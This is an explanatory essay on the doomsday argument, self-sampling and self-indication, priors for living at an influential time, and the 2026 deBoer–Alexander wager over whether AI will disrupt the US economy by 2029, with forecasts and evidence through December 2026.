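The doomsday argument depends on the self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were picked at random from everyone in your reference class who ever exists. The best-known way to block the argument is to add the self-indication assumption, under which your existence is evidence that many people exist. Olum (2000) defends this view in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* and traces it to Dennis Dieks. He argues that you are much more likely to exist at all if your species is long-lived.

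The two effects cancel exactly. In Bostrom's example, the odds of the smaller total against the larger started at 5 to 95. The larger total has a thousand times as many people, so your existence multiplies its odds by a thousand, making them 5 to 95,000. Your early birth rank then favors the smaller total by a thousand, which returns the odds to 5 to 95. Your estimate of the danger from nuclear war and pandemics is therefore the same as it was before you heard of either assumption.

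Bostrom rejects self-indication because of what it implies when people don't know their birth rank among all observers. He imagines physicists in 2100 with two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times more. The physicists are preparing an experiment to decide between them when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely to be true. In the limit, self-indication would make it certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers, which Bostrom thinks nobody can establish by reasoning alone.

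Rejecting self-indication can also lead to conclusions about physics without any measurement. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that humanity will die out early if an unmeasured digit of some physical constant is even, and will otherwise last for a very long time. The digit seems equally likely to be odd or even, yet the doomsday argument implies that it is almost certainly even. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except self-indication must accept the doomsday argument and some even stranger conclusions. Bostrom disagrees, believing that the doomsday argument ultimately fails, and says he has a way to resist it without self-indication.

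### Whether anyone was sampled

Some critics reject both assumptions because nobody was ever drawn at random from human history. *Doomsday Argument and the False Dilemma of Anthropic Reasoning* and the discussion below it argue that you exist because two particular people conceived you at a particular time, so you could have been born a few months earlier at most. Your birth rank was therefore bound to be near 117 billion whether humanity lasts another century or another million years, and it is no evidence of which will happen.

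Bostrom answers that self-sampling describes how confident to be, given what you know. It doesn't require a lottery of souls, or in his words a "time-travelling stochastic stork". A ball drawn from an urn is still a random sample after you read its number and study it under a microscope. One participant in the online discussion tried to separate the argument from our knowledge of our parents by imagining people who grow up in sealed eggs, ignorant of human reproduction, and hear only news reports about how many people exist. The defender of the no-sampling view said they should probably refuse to judge.

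Bostrom shows that the lack of a lottery doesn't refute self-sampling, but he gives less reason to think that we must adopt it. Each number in the urn is equally probable because we know that someone drew the ball blindly, whereas we only assume that each birth rank is equally probable, and the doomsday argument depends entirely on that assumption. The 5% is therefore a poor forecast of extinction. It is what someone would conclude from birth rank alone, after accepting self-sampling, Gott's prior and a particular reference class.

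The critics' point also weakens deBoer's argument. If people are not random draws from history, the fact that one life covers only 1/3,000 of the timeline does not make it improbable that Harari lives at a decisive moment. DeBoer can instead treat Harari's dates as fixed and the timing of the decisive event as random. But then he has to show that the event was equally likely to fall in any century, which is the assumption Alexander attacked.

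### The most influential time

The philosopher William MacAskill made the academic argument closest to deBoer's in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 essay that Toby Ord commented on. MacAskill measures a time's influence by how much good people can do for the long-run future with a given amount of resources. If civilization lasts a million centuries and we have no special information about ours, the prior probability that ours is the most influential is 1 in a million. Like deBoer, MacAskill concluded that the claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he didn't think the available arguments were strong enough.

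Ord replied that the prior should favor early times. Laplace's rule of succession, the formula used earlier for failed prophecies, does this. Before any centuries have passed, it gives an event a 1/2 chance of first occurring in the first century, 1/6 in the second and 1/12 in the third. After 2,000 centuries without the event, the chance for the next one is 1 in 2,002, and a longer possible future doesn't reduce it. Counting lifetimes, as Ord suggested, raises this chance to roughly 1 in 20.

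This kind of prior suits an event that can happen only once and closes off other possibilities, such as extinction. It suits a superlative such as "the most influential century" less well, because a later century could always be more influential. MacAskill's prior is also tiny only if the future is very long. It treats us as random members of history, and in the doomsday argument, treating ourselves that way makes a long future improbable. Someone who accepts Gott's formula and thinks that the most influential person in history is equally likely to be any human who ever lives should average over every possible total number of humans. The chance that this person is among the 8 billion alive now is then 8/(2 × 117), or 3.4%.

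Andreas Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, turns this connection into a new doomsday argument. It is very unlikely in advance that we are among the most important people who will ever exist, yet our era seems to be a crucial time. This would be less surprising if few people were still to come, so we should become more confident that humanity will not outlast the present era. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original. He adds that we could avoid its conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future at all. His argument matters for deBoer's because it shows that a low prior for being special can support a conclusion other than an ordinary future.

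Most of this concerns influence, while deBoer and Alexander argue mainly about how eventful our time will be. People living through enormous changes may have no way to steer them, and a decision made in a quiet century could shape everything after it. A singularity in Alexander's sense also doesn't have to be the largest change in history, so one could happen in our lifetime without contradicting MacAskill's low prior.

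MacAskill assigns a low prior probability to ours being the most influential time in history, but this does not rule out an eventful near future, which he takes seriously. In 2025, he and Fin Moorhouse wrote about how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

### How much evidence is extraordinary

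Rough numbers help illustrate Alexander's example of the Hollywood sign. Suppose one in a hundred maternity wards in Los Angeles has a view of the sign, and one in a billion elsewhere has a view of a convincing copy. Seeing the sign is then unlikely even in Los Angeles, but ten million times more likely there than elsewhere. A prior of 1 in 2,000 for being in Los Angeles therefore becomes odds of about 5,000 to 1 in favor.

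Evidence about a coming transformation is rarely one-sided, because rapid progress can also come before a plateau. Suppose the progress so far is ten times more probable if a transformation is coming than if it isn't. DeBoer's prior of 1 in 3,000 would rise only to 0.33%, so he could reasonably remain unconvinced. Alexander's 30% would rise to 81%. Two people could agree on every fact and how strong it is as evidence, and still disagree this much because one based his prior on a count of years and the other on growth.

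The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so several pieces together can raise a low probability much more than one can. Three pieces at ten to one each would raise a probability of 1 in 3,000 to 25%, and a fourth would raise it to 77%. But ten impressive results from similar AI systems may count for little more than one because they aren't independent, and the same may be true of ten forecasts from people who read each other's work.

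Reaching even odds takes a likelihood ratio of about 3,000 starting from deBoer's prior, about 2.3 from Alexander's 30%, and 4 or 5 from the 17% to 20% that comes from counting growth since before farming. DeBoer's demand for extraordinary evidence keeps nearly all its force against the claim that ours is the most important period in a human history that is mostly still to come, but ordinary evidence would be enough for the claim that a third economic revolution will come within a lifetime.

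## DeBoer's answer and the wager that followed

In his reply, deBoer maintained that people are by definition more likely to live in ordinary times than in extraordinary ones, and that we overrate our own era. He did not defend his count of calendar years. The definition is not enough to support his argument, because it implies that extraordinary times are rare but not how rare. A period that covers few of history's years may also include many of the people who have ever lived.

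Much of deBoer's reply is about physical limits. He thinks nobody will travel faster than light, upload a mind or escape death, and that AI will improve life without changing this. Alexander's argument doesn't depend on any of these feats. The agricultural and industrial revolutions broke no physical laws, and a third economic revolution wouldn't have to either. DeBoer himself expects that within a hundred years gene editing will "fundamentally transform many elements of human life".

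### The view from 1810, 1860 and 1910

DeBoer objects that Alexander's method would have given someone in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s just as much reason to think their times were extraordinary. Yet Alexander seems to believe the present matters more than any of those decades.

Most of those people would have been right by deBoer's own account. He dates the great change in daily life to about 1870 to 1970, so a child of the 1860s or the 1910s lived through much of it. The 1810s fall within the Industrial Revolution. The method also does not make every era look special. On the rough figures used earlier, world output grew from $5 billion in 10,000 BCE to $500 billion in 1500. An average forty years in that period accounts for about 0.16% of all log growth from 10,000 BCE to today, compared with 11% for deBoer's lifetime.

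The objection is stronger against people who expected a new revolution on the scale of farming or industry. By Hanson's definition none came, so anyone who forecast one in 1860 or 1910 was wrong. But if each of the three half-centuries from 1810 to 1960 had a 30% chance of bringing one, there was a 34% chance that none would, so its absence is not very surprising. DeBoer is right that this kind of prior can't show that the 2020s are more important than the 1910s. Alexander needs specific evidence about AI to show that.

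### The slowdown after 1970

DeBoer accepts Alexander's productivity figures for the sake of argument but answers that technological growth has been dramatically slower in the past fifty years than in the hundred before. He relies on the economist Robert J. Gordon, who goes through the American economy sector by sector in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* to show that growth slowed and why. DeBoer adds his own comparison of the fifteen years from Sputnik to Apollo 17 with the fifteen from the first iPhone to the iPhone 14.

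In a long footnote, deBoer imagines moving an American from 1910 to 1960, and another from 1960 to 2010. The first finds indoor plumbing, electric light, refrigerators and interstate highways, nearly all of them new to him. The second mostly finds better versions of things he already had. DeBoer gives these figures:

| United States | 1910 | 1960 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the first year of life | 15% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
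| Men's life expectancy | 45–50 | over 65 | 76 |
| Women's life expectancy | 50–55 | 73 | 81 |
| Households with a telephone | 10% | 90% | nearly all |

The infant mortality figures for 1960 and 2010 match the official record, but the one for 1910 looks too high. The official American series begins in 1915, at about 10%. Infant mortality fell by roughly 3% a year both between 1915 and 1960 and after 1960, so the proportional decline didn't slow. The absolute decline slowed a great deal, from about 74 fewer deaths per thousand births in the earlier period to about 20 fewer in the later one.

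Alexander's corn example supported counting by proportion, but the number of children saved seems a more natural measure for deaths, and it supports deBoer. However, a rate of 2.6% cannot fall by another seven points. DeBoer mentions such "ceiling effects" when he discusses plumbing and electricity. Because of them, a list of needs largely met by 1960 will also miss much of what came later. DeBoer's travelers are also American, while Alexander was measuring the output of the whole world, and much of Asia acquired electricity, piped water and antibiotics after 1960.

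Even so, the case for an American slowdown is good, and deBoer concludes from it that continuous exponential growth is "nonsense" and that progress may slow further. He is right to reject the idea of smooth, endless growth. But Alexander's estimate rests on two abrupt changes in the growth rate. Growth was very slow before both, so a slow half-century isn't evidence against a third.

A slowdown lowers the estimate somewhat, because on Alexander's measure less growth means fewer chances for a great change. If we count growth since before farming, another forty years at 2% a year gives about a 15% chance of a third revolution. At 1%, the chance is about 8%, still more than 200 times deBoer's 1 in 3,000.

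### When a trend will end

In May 2026, Alexander returned to the question of when trends end, this time to answer other skeptics. They often point out that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises steeply and then levels off. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander agrees but shows how bad forecasters have been at judging when growth will level off. Official projections of solar power repeatedly showed growth leveling off soon, but it continued. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted a flattening curve to measurements of AI capabilities by the research organization METR, and the next model released beat the forecast.

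Alexander writes that the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. An engineer could have worked out that ramjets, the last in a series of aircraft engines, would reach their limit at about 3,500 km/h. He says someone who doesn't understand the process should use Lindy's Law, which holds that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, the law implies that it will last about seven more years, with a 22% chance that it stops within two.

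This is the same rule Gott applied to the Berlin Wall. If we are observing a seven-year-old trend at a random point in its duration, the chance that it ends within two more years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. Alexander's default forecast for AI therefore assumes that we are not observing the trend at a special moment, which is a temporal Copernican principle, though a different one from deBoer's.

By the same rule, the slowdown, which was about 54 years old when the two men argued, had a 57% chance of lasting at least another forty years. That gives deBoer some support, but it leaves a 43% chance of a change, for better or worse. For industrial growth as a whole, which is about 250 years old, the chance of an end within forty years is 14%, and the end could be a collapse as easily as an acceleration.

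Both trends could also continue, with AI improving quickly while the economy grows slowly. Lindy's Law can't settle how much seven more years of better AI would change the economy.

### Seventeen conditions for a normal economy

In February 2026 deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that AI would not meaningfully disrupt the economy within three years. Kling quotes deBoer's reasoning in *AI and the Economy*. DeBoer chose economic indicators because he considers them measurable, whereas he says "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and let people change the criteria later.

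DeBoer would win only if 17 statements about the United States were all true on 14 February 2029. They include these six, as listed in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on a play-money prediction market:

| Indicator | Condition for deBoer to win |
|---|---|
| Unemployment | 18% or lower |
| GDP after inflation | Between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level |
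| Labor productivity | Growth of no more than 8% in any year, or 20% over the three years |
| S&P 500 share index | Between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level |
| Professional and business services | Employment down by no more than 35% |
| Occupational categories | None has lost half its jobs or more |

These limits are very wide. A 35% rise in GDP over three years requires growth of 10.5% a year. But they fit the dispute over the singularity. In the slowest of the new growth modes Hanson suggested, the economy would double every four years, which would break the GDP limit in less than two years. DeBoer explained in a comment on Kling's post that he had struggled to find limits that a catastrophe unrelated to AI would not break. The pandemic had pushed American unemployment to nearly 15% in 2020.

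DeBoer loses the bet if any one condition fails, so his chance of winning depends on how the conditions are related. Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* took bets on each one separately. In April 2026 traders gave the occupational condition a 71% chance of holding, the productivity condition 78%, and the others between 85% and 92%. If the 17 conditions were independent, his chance of winning would be the product of those probabilities, only 8%. If one disaster would cause every failure, it would be 71%, the same as for the least likely condition.

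In late February, traders on the market for the whole bet gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning, so they apparently expected failures to be correlated. The odds on individual conditions probably also overstate the risk of the safest ones, because few people will tie up even play money for three years to gain a few percent.

The occupational condition is weak because deBoer did not define "category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sorts workers into 23 major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. Only an upheaval could halve a major group in three years. According to one trader on Manifold, the biggest change the BLS projects for any major group between 2024 and 2034 is a rise of 12.4%. A small occupation could more easily lose half its jobs, and a second trader named interpreters and translators as already vulnerable. If each of 800 occupations had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance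 of losing half its jobs, the chance that at least one would do so is 55%.

Under this condition, deBoer could lose the bet in an economy that nearly everyone would call normal. Kling called the condition rash for this reason, and otherwise gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. On the forum LessWrong, the user zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

### Alexander's later date

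Alexander did not take the three-year bet. Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* quotes him as saying that his median date for AGI was the early 2030s and that large economic effects might take a few years more. He added, "If you want to make the same bet for 2036, I'm game."

DeBoer took this as a retreat. In an interview on 18 February, he accused AI's promoters of making extravagant claims and falling back on longer timescales when challenged, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a machine-written summary that describes the bet as unsettled. His complaint fits some promoters. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had said that month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027. The complaint fits Alexander less well. He had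 worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, but says he gave events only about a 20% chance of moving that fast.

In June 2026, Alexander set out his forecasts in detail in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He allows for a "diffusion gap" between when AI could do 90% of those jobs and when it actually does half of them, because companies have to adopt the technology and regulators have to permit it. He thinks there is a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI has automated more than half of jobs by the late 2030s.

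Alexander's forecasts are compatible with a normal economy in February 2029. If the two forecasts are independent, the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 and the gap then lasts less than three years is 25% of 25%, or about 6%. Even then, AI might not reach half of knowledge work until 2030, well after the bet ends. DeBoer could lose through a smaller disruption, so Alexander's chance of winning would have been higher than 6%, but his forecasts gave him no strong reason to accept.

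For the same reason, a win for deBoer would be weak evidence about who was right in 2024. If a normal economy in 2029 has a 98% probability on deBoer's view and 90% on Alexander's, that outcome would favor deBoer by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. An abnormal economy would favor Alexander by five to one, provided AI had caused it.

A bet ending in 2036 would distinguish between the two views much better. Kling, who favored deBoer in a three-year bet, expects many or all of deBoer's limits to be broken within six to eight years. But deBoer would need new limits for a ten-year bet, because a 35% rise in GDP over that period takes growth of only about 3% a year, and the American economy grew faster than that in the 1990s.

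### The evidence by December 2026

Nearly ten months into the three years, productivity is well within deBoer's limits. The BLS reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Three years at that rate would add up to 6.4%, compared with his limit of 20%. After a first year at 2.1%, productivity would have to grow by more than 8% a year for the next two years to exceed the limit.

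AI's abilities have changed much faster. In September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's AI agents found the solution, but the credit is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with a colleague, which OpenAI denies having seen. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) wrote that AI was changing mathematical research in a "seismic and irreversible way" and that some of his colleagues had been in denial about it. He thought the controversy over the announcement would probably help their case for now. Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026) had already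 described AI systems solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In November, Alexander (2026) reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions.

These results make several of deBoer's 2024 claims outdated. He called drug discovery one of the "very, very few places" where the excitement about AI might be justified, and mathematics now clearly belongs on that list. He also wrote that large language models do not start from fixed rules and build understanding step by step. Whatever happens inside them, AI systems now produce long proofs in which every step has to follow from the rules. His point that such models work by probability, and so will always make some errors, still holds, but it matters less in mathematics, where someone can check the proofs and throw out the bad ones. Success in mathematics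 has no bearing on his complaint that AI had failed to produce a complete grammar of a human language.

His economic claims have held up better. In the February interview, he argued that the internet and the smartphone had reshaped culture but left productivity growth about where it was in the mid-1990s. TBPN Digest puts 2025 growth at 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, but deBoer was wary of reading much into that figure. The 2.1% reported since then gives him no reason to change his mind.

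AI has met deBoer's 2025 demand, "Show me", in mathematics, but it has not yet brought visible change on the scale of the car or electrification. If ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gets as much time as deBoer allowed the car, it has until 2047 to bring such change.
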